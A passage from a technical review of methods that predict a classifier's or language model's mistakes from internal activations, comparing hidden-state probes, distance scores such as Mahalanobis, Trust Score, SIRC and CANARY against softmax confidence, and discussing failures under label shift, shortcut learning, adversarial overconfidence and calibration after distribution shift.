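| Full method | 0.939 | 0.856 | 0.814 |
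| Separate network trained on the pictures | 0.917 | 0.806 | 0.776 |

The sparse features made the information in the raw activations easier to use. Most of the improvement came from the last stage, which adapts the features to finding errors. Without that stage, the method did worse than a separate network given only the images, so access to the hidden layers was no advantage in itself.

Ma and colleagues did not include the MSP in their comparison, so it is unclear how much the method adds to CLIP's own confidence. The test errors also came from the same types of corruption and attack as the training errors.

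The sparse features give some idea of what changes when CLIP fails. Of the 1,000 most often active, 703 were specific to one or a few classes when CLIP was right, compared with 586 when it made ordinary mistakes. The rest were ambiguous or concerned the picture's style.

### Better ranking without better probabilities

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in a picture and names each one. It can put a box in the wrong place, draw two boxes for one object, mark empty background or give the wrong name. In *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*, Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026) estimated the probability of each kind of error for every box. One version of their estimator used the detector's outputs and the size and position of the box. The other also used the detector's internal features. They fitted both versions on 750 labelled images, tuned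 them on 375 and tested them on another 375.

This is a fairer test of hidden activations than a comparison with the MSP alone, because both versions learn from the same labels. Nakaya and colleagues repeated it in 16 conditions, combining two datasets, two pairs of random seeds and four stages of training. Internal features improved the ranking, on average across the kinds of error, in 15 of the 16 conditions.

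The features rarely improved the probabilities, however. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability of an error and the outcome (1 or 0), improved in only 4 conditions. The log loss improved in 5 and the calibration error in 3. An estimator like this can help choose which boxes to check, but its probabilities would need correcting before anyone used them to estimate the size of a gap.

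The gain also depended on the kind of error. Internal features improved the ranking in all 16 conditions for misplaced boxes, duplicates and boxes on background, but in only 2 of the 16 for boxes whose only error was the wrong class. Wrong-class errors are the most like an image classifier's mistakes, so the overall result is weak evidence that the same approach would help with image classifiers.

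### Language models and questions with checkable answers

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words or word pieces, called tokens. On a multiple-choice question it works as a classifier, since one can compare the probabilities of the answer letters. On a mathematics problem or a programming task, one can still check whether the answer is right, but there is no single probability to use as the confidence. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares its probe on medical questions with three substitutes:

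- the average entropy of the token probabilities
- the share of three resampled answers that agree with the original one
- the probability of "yes" when the prompt asks whether an answer is correct.

Most error predictors for language models are linear probes on the hidden state, which is the list of activations at one token and one layer.

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trains two probes on a model's hidden states, one to predict the right answer and one to predict the answer the model will choose. The first was right more often than the model on every benchmark, and the second often exceeded 90% accuracy. The hidden states therefore contained information that could correct some of the model's mistakes, and a disagreement between the two probes is a natural warning that the model's answer may be wrong.

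*LENS* (Guo, 2025) predicts whether an answer is correct from how it forms across the layers. The method applies the model's output layer to the hidden state at every layer to get answer probabilities at each one. A linear model then combines these into one confidence score. Guo used the scores to choose among the answers of five models released between 2021 and 2023. On six datasets, this was 0.8 to 6.5 percentage points more accurate than choosing the answer with the highest output probability. Each test set had only 250 questions, so the smaller gains may be due to chance. Each score was also fitted using up to 250 labelled questions, whereas the output probabilities were not adjusted using labelled data. Part of the gain may therefore come from putting the five models' confidences on the same scale.

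**Choosing the target.** Chen, Hu and Hong (2025), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, address poor probabilities by changing the predictor's training targets. They train a probe on each of the model's attention heads, the units that combine information from different tokens. They then train one predictor on the combined activations of the heads whose probes are most accurate. Its targets are observed accuracies rather than 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 64% of the answers with preliminary scores between 0.7 and 0.8 are right, each of those answers has a target of 0.64.

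The best single heads classified reasoning steps with up to 85% accuracy, but for mathematics problems, another model had written the wrong steps by altering correct ones. A probe that detects these planted errors might not detect a model's own mistakes, since the model may have assigned those steps a high probability when it generated them.

Some probes predict whether a model will answer correctly before it produces any tokens. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) applied linear probes to hidden states recorded after the model had processed the question, using models from three families with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes predicted correctness better than methods without access to the hidden states, and better than the models' written confidence estimates. The probes' accuracy stopped improving at the middle layers.

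A probe of this kind may only detect that a question is hard, which simpler methods can also do. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) finds that the length of a programming task alone predicts better than chance whether the model's code will pass its tests. The study therefore uses a straight-line fit to predict each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state from prompt length, and trains a second probe on the residuals. This removes only the linear effects of length, so the second probe could still use nonlinear ones.

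The words a model has already written are another simple source of information to compare with its hidden states. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. It predicts correctness from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only the 412 attempts that had not yet stated an answer. Hidden states gave an AUROC of 0.758, while the average and lowest token probabilities gave 0.515. The gain of 0.243 is uncertain, with an interval from 0.129 to 0.365, because this group had only 45 wrong answers.

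Token probabilities were a weak baseline. When the study also tried classifiers that use the text itself, the hidden states no longer beat all of them across different questions. They still helped to tell apart two answers to the same question, where question difficulty can't explain the result.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (October 2026) set a stricter standard in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They decided in advance that a probe would count as using information in the hidden states only if its AUROC was at least 0.05 above that of the best baseline without them. That baseline used 11 features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model checked or reversed its own work. On hard mathematics problems, the probe scored 0.81 for both the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, while the text features scored 0.78 and 0.77.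 The probe was reliably better but missed the required margin for both models. Adding its score to the text features improved on the text features alone, so the score contains some information that those features lack.

The probe was also well calibrated overall, yet it missed many mistakes. Subhnil and colleagues restarted the reasoning from many intermediate points to find where each wrong attempt had failed. With the larger model, the probe gave at least a 50% chance of being correct to 81% of the attempts that a single step had ruined, and to 47% of the wrong attempts that could still have succeeded from every point tested. A well-calibrated probe can miss these mistakes because most attempts were correct and a wrong one can look much like them. A probe with different training targets and a different training procedure ranked the two kinds of failure in the opposite order, so which mistakes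 a probe misses depends partly on how it is trained.

**New datasets.** The probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues learned from general trivia questions and still predicted success on several other sets of factual questions. They did much worse on questions that required mathematical reasoning, possibly because success in mathematics depends on steps the model has not yet taken when the probe is applied. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes transferred between similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, but failed on very different ones. The earlier researchers concluded that language models represent several kinds of truthfulness, not just one. Anyone who applies such a probe to a new kind of task will therefore probably need labelled answers from that task, at least to check whether the probe still works.

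## What do activations add once confidence is taken into account?

The simplest distance scores don't require examples of the classifier's mistakes, whereas a second model needs many to learn from. These scores measure how far a picture's penultimate-layer features lie from those of the training pictures, on the assumption that a network is less reliable far from its training data. The density of on/off patterns relies on the same assumption, but a distance also reflects how strongly each unit responds.

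### Three distance scores

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a score based on the Mahalanobis distance. They average the features of each class's training pictures to get a vector μ. They also compute one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which records how much the features vary around their class averages and which ones vary together. The squared distance of a new picture with features h from a class is

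(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

and the picture's score is its distance from the closest class. A difference counts for less in a direction where the features normally vary a lot. If a picture differs from the average cat by 0.5 in one channel, that is five standard deviations when the standard deviation is 0.1, but only one when it is 0.5.

Lee and colleagues designed the score to detect unfamiliar images and deliberate attacks. On a CIFAR-10 network, the score distinguished images of house numbers from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.939, against 0.899 for the MSP.

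*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales every feature vector to length 1 and measures the distance from the input to the k-th nearest training image of any class, so it doesn't need class averages.

*To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) presents the Trust Score, which is designed to detect mistakes. The method first discards the training pictures in each class that have the sparsest surroundings. It then divides the distance from the input to the nearest remaining picture of any other class by the distance to the nearest one of the predicted class. A score below 1 means that another class is closer than the predicted one.

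In the three-channel network from earlier, every training dog has activations of (2, 1, 0) and every training cat has (0, 1, 2). The three unusual dogs get these scores:

| Dog picture | Prediction | MSP | Distance to dogs | Distance to cats | Trust Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint | dog | 0.60 | 2.01 | 2.20 | 1.09 |
| Next to a cat | cat | 0.88 | 3.00 | 2.24 | 1.34 |
| Cat-like | cat | 0.95 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 5.00 |

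The three pictures' distances to the closest class are 2.01, 2.24 and 0.50, which makes the cat-like dog look safest and the correctly classified faint dog look risky. The Trust Score ranks the pictures in the same order as the MSP, so it adds nothing here.

Jiang, Kim and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier when the Trust Score is high and probably disagrees when it is low. This result does not guarantee that the score detects mistakes, because even the best possible classifier is often wrong on ambiguous inputs. In their experiments, the Trust Score identified correct predictions better than the classifier's own confidence when there were few or a moderate number of features, but the task was harder with many.

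### Ranking mistakes by distance alone

Shin and Kim compared these scores on 77 shifted test sets for networks trained on ImageNet. The sets were the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at five severities, ImageNet-R, and ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that are unusually hard to classify. The table gives the average AUROC for ranking mistakes on a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and two convolutional networks:

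| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Trust Score | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |

All three distances do worse than the MSP on every network. The Trust Score comes closest, and it is the only one that takes the predicted class into account.

An AUROC of 0.42 is worse than guessing and means that the ViT-B/16's wrong predictions tend to lie closer to a class average than its correct ones. Yet the same kind of network is among the best for detecting unfamiliar pictures with this distance. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) report that a threshold that keeps 95% of familiar pictures also lets through 31% of unfamiliar ones on a ViT-B/16 of this type, against 58% on a more accurate transformer. They trace the difference to the lengths of the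 feature vectors, which vary far more in the second network than they would under the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis distance. They propose scaling all vectors to the same length, but this raises the ViT-B/16's AUROC for mistakes only to 0.456.

The poor result also depends on the type of shift. On ObjectNet, a separately collected set of object photographs, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.800 with the ViT-B/16, not far below the MSP's 0.822.

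### Why a distance can add so little

The MSP is insensitive to small changes along 767 of the ViT-B/16's 768 feature directions, which seems to leave plenty of room for improvement. In the three-channel network, the MSP depends only on the difference between the first and third channels, so activations of (0, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 3) both give an MSP of 0.88. However, the first picture looks like a slightly faint cat, while the second contains evidence for both animals.

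However, every smooth score that reduces the features to one number has this property, including most distances. Shin and Kim accept that the argument shows where additional information could be, but not that there is any. The ImageNet networks' 1,000 logits could preserve all 768 features, and the loss comes from reducing those logits to one number.

A distance can rank mistakes well and still add nothing to the MSP. Suppose half of a network's predictions have a confidence of 0.95 and half have 0.60, and each value matches the share of predictions in that half that are correct. If the pictures in the first half are all at distance 1 from the training data and those in the second half are all at distance 2, the distance and the confidence each have an AUROC of 0.75. Combining them still gives 0.75, because the distance can't separate right from wrong predictions that have the same confidence.

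Shin and Kim argue that, in practice, a distance between features largely measures how clearly an image belongs to one class, which the maximum softmax probability (MSP) already reflects. This is because training moves the features of different classes apart in the directions that the final layer uses.

One experiment on the ViT-B/16 varied three parts of a distance score: which directions to remove from the features first, which distance formula to use, and whether to compare a picture with training pictures of the predicted class or of all classes. On ordinary validation pictures, using the predicted class raised the AUROC by 5.6 points on average, while the choice of directions changed it by 2.1 points and the formula by 1.5. Combining the distances with the maximum softmax probability (MSP) reduced the advantage of using the predicted class to about 0.2 points on every network.

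That small advantage matters more on ImageNet-A, where distances to the predicted class improved on the MSP for every network. Distances to the whole training set helped less, and they made the ViT-B/16's ranking worse.

Shin and Kim's results don't strongly support their conclusion that a distance must leave out the main directions of variation to add anything to the MSP. When they varied the share of directions removed from 0 to 90%, the AUROC of the combined score changed by at most 0.0021. On Swin-B, another transformer, it changed by less than 0.001, while adding the distance to the MSP raised AUROC by 0.0079. Most of that gain would therefore remain if the distance used all the features.

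### Adding a distance can make the ranking worse

Gogulapati fitted a logistic regression on the MSP, the entropy and the distance to the predicted class's average, using 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, 76 of which the network got wrong. On ordinary test pictures, this regression had an AUROC of 0.881, against 0.924 for a regression on the MSP and entropy alone. The 5,000 predictions it ranked safest included 34 mistakes, compared with 8 for the regression without the distance.

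Gogulapati also set thresholds that guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most 5% among accepted predictions. With 1,000 labelled pictures for setting the thresholds, the network kept 84.8% of its test predictions using entropy and 80.6% using entropy combined with distance. With 250 labelled pictures, it kept 70.8% using entropy, but no threshold on the combination met the guarantee.

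Redundancy would explain why the distance didn't help, but not why it did harm. Gogulapati suggests that it did harm because confidences crowd together near 1. The MSP had a standard deviation of 0.074, so values of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by only 0.12 standard deviations. A modest difference in distance, even one that is mostly noise, can then reverse the order of two such inputs. This explanation is untested, and the experiment used one training run and a simple distance, but the explanation is a good reason to take care when putting the two scores on a common scale.

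### SIRC

*Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) proposes SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination), a combination that protects the MSP's ranking. SIRC is meant for a classifier that receives images of both familiar and unknown classes, and has to reject the images of unknown classes as well as the familiar ones it misclassifies.

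SIRC combines the MSP with a second score that tends to be lower for unfamiliar pictures. One choice is the sum of the absolute values of the features. Another is minus the length of the residual, the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of variation. If z is the number of standard deviations by which a picture's second score exceeds the average for familiar pictures, the risk with the standard settings is

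(1 − MSP) × (1 + e^−(z + 3)).

For an average picture, the second factor is 1.05, so the risk is close to one minus the MSP. At z = −5, the factor is 8.4, and a prediction with an MSP of 0.9 would have a risk of 0.84 instead of 0.105. But a prediction with an MSP of 0.9999 would have a risk of only 0.0008, so even very unusual features add little risk when the network is extremely confident.

SIRC's standard settings use only the mean and standard deviation of the second score, so it needs no examples of mistakes. On a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, both second scores had an AUROC of about 0.48 for ordinary mistakes, slightly worse than guessing. Adding them to the MSP lowered its AUROC of 0.904 by less than 0.002. The residual did make SIRC better at detecting unfamiliar pictures. With it, the average AUROC for telling unknown classes from correct predictions rose from 0.910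 to 0.926.

### How CANARY combines distance and confidence

CANARY, the method that Shin and Kim built on their redundancy argument, compares each picture with its predicted class and learns how much weight the distance deserves:

1. Take the training pictures that the network classifies correctly and find the 512 directions in which their penultimate features vary most. Remove these directions from all feature vectors. On the ViT-B/16, this leaves 256 of 768 dimensions.
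2. For a new picture, measure the distance to the 100th nearest of those training pictures in the predicted class.
3. Convert the distance into the share of correctly classified validation pictures that have a larger distance. Convert the MSP into the share whose MSP is no higher.
4. Compute w × ln(MSP share) + (1 − w) × ln(distance share). A lower result means a riskier prediction.

The weight w is chosen to rank mistakes best on ordinary validation pictures, and is 0.95 for the ViT-B/16. Suppose picture A has an MSP share of 0.40 and a distance share of 0.02, while picture B has 0.35 and 0.50. A scores −1.07 and B scores −1.03, so A ranks as riskier because its score is lower, even though its MSP is higher. Converting to shares also spreads out confidences that cluster near 1, which may avoid the harm in Gogulapati's experiment.

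CANARY needs labels for the training pictures, to group them by class and leave out mistakes, and for the validation pictures, to compute the shares and choose w. It needs no test labels or examples of the shift.

The nearest-neighbour distance in step 2 is a safe choice because the shape of the feature distribution differs between networks. Used alone on validation pictures, it scored an AUROC of 0.747 on ViT-B/16 and 0.760 on Swin-B. A Gaussian with a separate covariance for each class scored 0.748 and 0.740 respectively, and one with a shared covariance scored 0.728 and 0.754.

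The method takes one pass through the network. Shin and Kim measured an extra 50 microseconds per picture, and the stored features for ImageNet take up about 0.6 GB.

### The size of the gains

Shin and Kim tested five networks on the 77 shifted sets, which makes 385 combinations. By excess AURC, CANARY was at least as good as the MSP in 382 of them. By AUROC it was in 379, and its largest loss was 0.0002. The average improvements are small, however. The version of SIRC in this table uses the residual:

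| Network | MSP, ordinary pictures | MSP, shifted | SIRC, shifted | CANARY, shifted | CANARY's gain over MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8783 | 0.8537 | 0.8471 | 0.8545 | 0.0008 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8757 | 0.8389 | 0.8407 | 0.8401 | 0.0012 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8714 | 0.8531 | 0.8533 | 0.8576 | 0.0045 |
| Swin-B | 0.8607 | 0.8298 | 0.8316 | 0.8377 | 0.0079 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8482 | 0.8318 | 0.8317 | 0.8406 | 0.0088 |

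On ViT-B/16, CANARY correctly orders 8 more of every 10,000 pairs of a right and a wrong prediction. On EfficientNet-B4, it correctly orders 88 more, which removes about 5% of the wrongly ordered pairs. The count of 382 out of 385 combinations makes the method look more powerful than these figures do, because it includes even slight improvements. The combinations are also far from independent, since 75 of every 77 use corrupted versions of the same photographs.

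SIRC was slightly better than CANARY on ResNet-50 but less reliable. Its AUROC matched or exceeded the MSP's in only 215 combinations, and its largest loss was 0.039. A high weight on the MSP limits how much harm CANARY can do, but the choice of distance matters too. Shin and Kim used the same method to combine the MSP with a measure of how poorly a few main directions reproduce an image's features. This measure ignores the predicted class, and the combined score was worse than the MSP in six of eight tests, by up to 0.027.

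CANARY helped more on natural pictures than on artificial corruptions. It raised EfficientNet-B4's AUROC from 0.813 to 0.841 on ImageNet-R and from 0.802 to 0.820 on ObjectNet, but didn't change the ViT-B/16's result on ObjectNet. For Swin-B on ObjectNet, a variant of the Mahalanobis score that subtracts the distance to the average of all training pictures did better than CANARY, with 0.822 against 0.809. But on the ViT-B/16 this variant averaged only 0.504 over the 77 shifted sets, so it would be risky to choose it without labelled examples of the shift.

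On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, CANARY raised the AUROC from 0.7915 to 0.7959 on one network and from 0.7871 to 0.7882 on another. The fDBD detector, which uses the distance from the features to the decision boundaries, scored higher on both, with 0.8007 and 0.7996. But on the ImageNet networks, fDBD's AUROC was as much as 0.066 below that of the MSP.

### Where confidence is weak

In the table, CANARY's gains are larger for networks whose MSP is worse at ranking mistakes on ordinary images. Four more ImageNet networks roughly follow this pattern. Before any shift occurs, one could therefore use ordinary validation data to predict how much CANARY will help.

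Shin and Kim also compared two versions of the ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final stage of training. The MSP's AUROC on ordinary pictures was 0.878 for one version, where CANARY gained 0.0008 under shift, and 0.865 for the other, where it gained 0.0042. They conclude that the quality of the MSP drives the gain. The comparison rules out the architecture as the cause, but the final stage of training changes the features as well as the MSP, so the comparison can't fully separate their effects.

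A weak MSP may also have a simpler fix. Cattelan and Silva (2024), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, divide each image's logits by a measure of their size and use the highest result as the confidence. This corrected how many classifiers ranked inputs by confidence, including under distribution shift, and the quality of selective classification then depended almost entirely on the classifier's accuracy. This correction was not among Shin and Kim's 19 baselines, so the logits alone may be enough to achieve some of CANARY's gain on networks like EfficientNet-B4.

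*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) provides a more direct comparison. Heng and Soh measure how close a picture's features are to those of training pictures the network classified correctly, and subtract how close they are to those of pictures it got wrong. The idea comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics, which implies that the best ranking uses the ratio of how common such features are among correct predictions to how common they are among mistakes. They then add this difference to the logit margin.

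Their test sets mix ordinary and shifted ImageNet pictures. The table gives the excess AURC divided by that of a random ranking, so lower is better, for EVA, a large image classifier, and a version of CLIP. The distances are Mahalanobis for EVA and nearest-neighbour for CLIP:

| Score | EVA | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.264 | 0.387 |
| Ordinary distance | 0.284 | 0.474 |
| Difference between distances | 0.180 | 0.225 |
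| Logit margin | 0.172 | 0.200 |
| Margin and difference | 0.157 | 0.163 |

Knowing where the network made its training mistakes greatly improved the distance score. But switching from the MSP to the margin provides most of the total improvement without using hidden activations (0.092 of 0.107 for EVA and 0.187 of 0.224 for CLIP). The difference between distances would also provide most of it alone, so it largely overlaps with the margin.

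The margin is not always a better baseline than the MSP. Kalita and Singh found the two nearly equal on smaller datasets, and Heng and Soh found the margin slightly worse on product reviews. A study that adds activations to the MSP should therefore also report the margin, as Heng and Soh do.

### A better ranking is not a better gap estimate

CANARY's score of −1.07 for picture A is not in units of loss, and a conversion to loss fitted on ordinary validation pictures may be wrong after a distribution shift. Shin and Kim, Heng and Soh, and Xia and Bouganis evaluate only how well their scores rank or separate inputs, so their results do not show whether adding activations makes estimates of the gap more accurate.

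Gogulapati's regressions produce probabilities of error. Adding the distance made these probabilities match observed error rates more closely, lowering the average difference from 0.026 to 0.019, but worsened the ranking on the same pictures, reducing the AUROC by 0.042. The Brier score barely changed, going from 0.0533 to 0.0535.

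## Where do these estimators fail?

Gogulapati's distance made the ranking worse on images from the same source as the training data. Failures are larger on data from new sources. A different method can avoid some of these failures, but no label-free method can detect a change in the correct labels that leaves the inputs unchanged.

### The same inputs with different answers

A network computes its activations and probabilities from the pixels alone, so if two hospitals send it the same mix of X-rays, any label-free estimator returns the same gaps for both. If the diagnoses for those X-rays differ between the hospitals, the estimates must be wrong for at least one of them.

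Suppose every X-ray either shows a shadow or is clear. Of 100 training patients, 20 have a shadow, and 16 of those are ill. The other 80 have clear X-rays, and 4 of those are ill. The network predicts illness whenever it finds a shadow, so it is wrong about 8 patients. It then moves to a new hospital, where half of the unlabelled X-rays show a shadow. There are at least two possible explanations:

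- **Different referrals.** The hospital sees more patients with shadows, but a shadow means the same as before.
- **More illness.** The share of ill patients has risen from 20% to 60%. As before, 80% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones have a shadow.

| X-ray | Error rate in training | Different referrals | More illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Clear | 5% | 5% | 24% |
| All | 8% | 12.5% | 14% |

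The two explanations give similar error rates for the whole hospital but very different ones for a single X-ray. Clear X-rays are safer than unclear ones under the first explanation but riskier under the second, and we can't tell from any hidden unit which explanation is right.

Garg and colleagues prove the general result for the case where we know the full distributions of the labelled training data and the new inputs. We can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data if and only if our assumptions leave just one possibility for the label probabilities of each new input. If two possibilities remain, a classifier could predict, wherever they disagree, a label that is less likely under the first than under the second. It would make more mistakes under the first, but the available data would be the same under both, so we couldn't tell which accuracy was correct.

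A particular classifier can still have the same error rate under both explanations. Garg and colleagues use an example with these two explanations to conclude that the error rates differ for every classifier, but their derivation has a sign error, and the two rates are equal in symmetric cases. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem.

If we know which explanation is right, we can estimate the error rate. If only the mix of inputs has changed (covariate shift), we reweight the training patients by how much more or less common their kind of X-ray has become. Shadows have gone from 20% to 50%, so each of the 4 mistakes on shadows counts 2.5 times and each of the 4 mistakes on clear X-rays counts 0.625 times. The estimate is 12.5 mistakes per 100 patients. If only the mix of classes has changed (label shift), we reweight by class instead and get 14. Reweighting for covariate shift also requires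 the training data to include every kind of input found in the new data.

Both methods also work with features instead of pixels, provided that the features contain everything relevant to the label. Features from a hidden layer could be used, but this adds another assumption that unlabelled data can't confirm.

Labelling 50 clear X-rays from the new hospital can show which explanation is right, because we would expect two or three mistakes under the first and 12 under the second.

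### Mistakes that look typical

Even when the correct answers have not changed, an input can resemble the wrong class in every respect the network measures. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY can't detect such inputs, because the network's confidence is high and their features are close to those of the predicted class. The self-entropy estimate, the distance scores and label-free DPS share this weakness.

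How often a mistake looks typical of its predicted class depends on the network. On two convolutional networks for CIFAR-100, CANARY's distance alone separated mistakes from correct predictions with an AUROC of only about 0.55 to 0.57, compared with about 0.75 on vision transformers. Most of the convolutional networks' mistakes therefore looked about as typical as correct predictions did. CANARY still improved on the MSP for ImageNet-A because many of that dataset's hard pictures do have unusual features.

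Shortcut learning systematically causes mistakes on inputs that look typical. A network learns a shortcut when it relies on something that accompanies a class in training but isn't part of it. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) describes networks that detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead. It may then confidently classify untreated patients, who most need a correct diagnosis, as healthy because their X-rays, like those of most healthy patients, show no tube.

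The coloured digits of Deng and colleagues are a similar case. DPS revealed a problem there because it compared each digit with its true class. If the colour makes the network choose the wrong class, the evidence for that class may look normal.

An attacker can also create such inputs on purpose. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) changed each pixel of CIFAR-10 test pictures by up to a tenth of its range. The network's average confidence was 0.949 on the original pictures and rounded to 1.000 on the altered ones. When they used low confidence to detect the altered pictures, the AUROC was 0.034, meaning that the network was almost always more confident on an altered picture than on an original one. Their own training method raised the AUROC only to 0.512, about the same as guessing.

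Shin and Kim suggest combining CANARY with other information, such as the distance to the decision boundary or simple pixel checks, but have not tested this. Labelled examples can reveal a shortcut only if they include cases where it fails, such as patients with fluid but no tube.

### Confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues prove that ReLU networks become more certain in almost every direction as inputs move far from the training data. Multiplying all of an input's values by a growing factor moves it along a straight path. The network has a finite number of linear regions, and each is convex, so the path can't return to a region it has left and must eventually stay in one. In that region, every logit changes at a constant rate, so the logit with the highest rate eventually leads the others by a growing margin.

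Suppose the logits in that last region are 2a + 1 for dog and a + 3 for cat. The difference is a − 2, so the confidence is 0.88 at a = 4 and 0.9997 at a = 10. A temperature of 2 halves the difference, but it still grows with a, and the confidence reaches 0.9997 at a = 18. The proof requires only that no two classes' logits have exactly the same rates of change in a region, which is nearly always true of a trained network.

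Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to pictures. But Hein and colleagues typically had to multiply random noise by only 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network to reach 99.9% confidence. After they moved all values back into the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the pictures.

Real pictures from other datasets are a milder problem. The same CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.800 on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. That is far too high, but it is lower than the network's average confidence on its own test pictures, and the MSP separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.850. The MSP is therefore still useful for ranking such pictures, but a gap estimated from it would be much too small.

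Some activation-based scores also level off along the path. Once the path stays in one region, the on/off pattern is fixed, so a pattern-based density gives the same risk at a = 100 as at a = 10,000. Cosine-based scores, such as DPS, level off because the proportions between channels stabilise. An ordinary distance between features keeps growing, so it should detect these inputs easily.

Hein and colleagues tested two remedies that change the training. One adds noise pictures to every batch and penalises the network for being confident about them. The other, called ACET, first alters each noise picture to make the network as confident as possible, and penalises the confidence on the altered version. These are the average confidences of the CIFAR-10 networks:

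| Pictures | Ordinary training | Noise added | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test set | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

Neither method made the network less accurate on CIFAR-10. Both worked well on pictures of house numbers but had no effect on CIFAR-100, whose pictures look more like the training data. They also don't help with a network that is already trained.

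### Calibration after a shift

Milder changes in the data also affect the size of the estimated gaps. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is an early large comparison of how well different methods estimate uncertainty after a shift. Garg and colleagues cite it as evidence that networks calibrated on their training distribution are seldom calibrated on a new one.

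Some newer networks are underconfident on ordinary pictures. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found this in three newer image classifiers, which it compared with three older ones on ImageNet and 97 shifted versions of it. Calibration error here is the average difference between confidence and accuracy among predictions of similar confidence. ConvNeXt, one of the newer networks, was more accurate than an older vision transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a larger calibration error (0.094 against 0.038).

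Distribution shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy. This worsens an overconfident network's calibration but can improve an underconfident one's. On a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, calibration error rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older networks and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones.

Temperature scaling can therefore do harm. It reduced ConvNeXt's calibration error on ordinary images from 0.094 to 0.016, but it did this by raising the network's confidence, which removes the safety margin. On EVA, another of the newer networks, it increased calibration error by 0.018 under strong corruption and by 0.034 under the strongest. A self-entropy estimate that is too high on familiar data may be better left uncorrected when a severe shift is likely.

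These results may not hold outside ImageNet. On four medical datasets, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whether old or new. Training on more relevant images doesn't guarantee good calibration either. On corrupted satellite images, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a higher average calibration error for networks pretrained on satellite data than for general-purpose ones, at every severity of every kind of corruption tested.

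Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested remedies for poor calibration on 420 networks and eight tasks, with realistic shifts such as new hospital scanners and new locations for wildlife cameras. For a single network, the most effective remedy was to add a few unrelated pictures of textures to the data used for calibration. Averaging several networks also helped, and worked best when each network was calibrated beforehand, without the textures. Networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch. But improving calibration after a shift often worsened it on familiar data.

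Roschewitz and colleagues found that methods designed for distribution shifts did not necessarily improve much on simpler ones. These included a method that uses hidden activations to set a separate temperature for each image, based on the distances to its nearest neighbours at several layers.

Dong and colleagues show how much labels from the new setting can help. They trained networks on two sets of handwritten digits and tested them on photographs of house numbers. Their own method uses unlabelled photographs during training. It tries to make pictures with the same output have the same average label probabilities in the old and new data. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points:

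| Network | No correction | Temperature scaling | Unlabelled photographs | Labelled photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 21.5 | 1.0 |
| ResNet-20 | 68.2 | 68.1 | 36.8 | 0.5 |
| DenseNet-40 | 80.8 | 77.2 | 38.4 | 0.9 |

Temperature scaling on the old data barely reduced the error. Using the unlabelled photographs removed about half to two thirds of it, and using labels removed nearly all of it. The experiment doesn't show how few labels would be enough.

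### Unfamiliar inputs that the network gets right

An estimator can also predict a large gap where there is none. Deng and colleagues tested a network on pictures from a different dataset, STL-10, and its accuracy fell by less than 20%. An estimator that treats all unfamiliar inputs as risky would give many false alarms on pictures like these.

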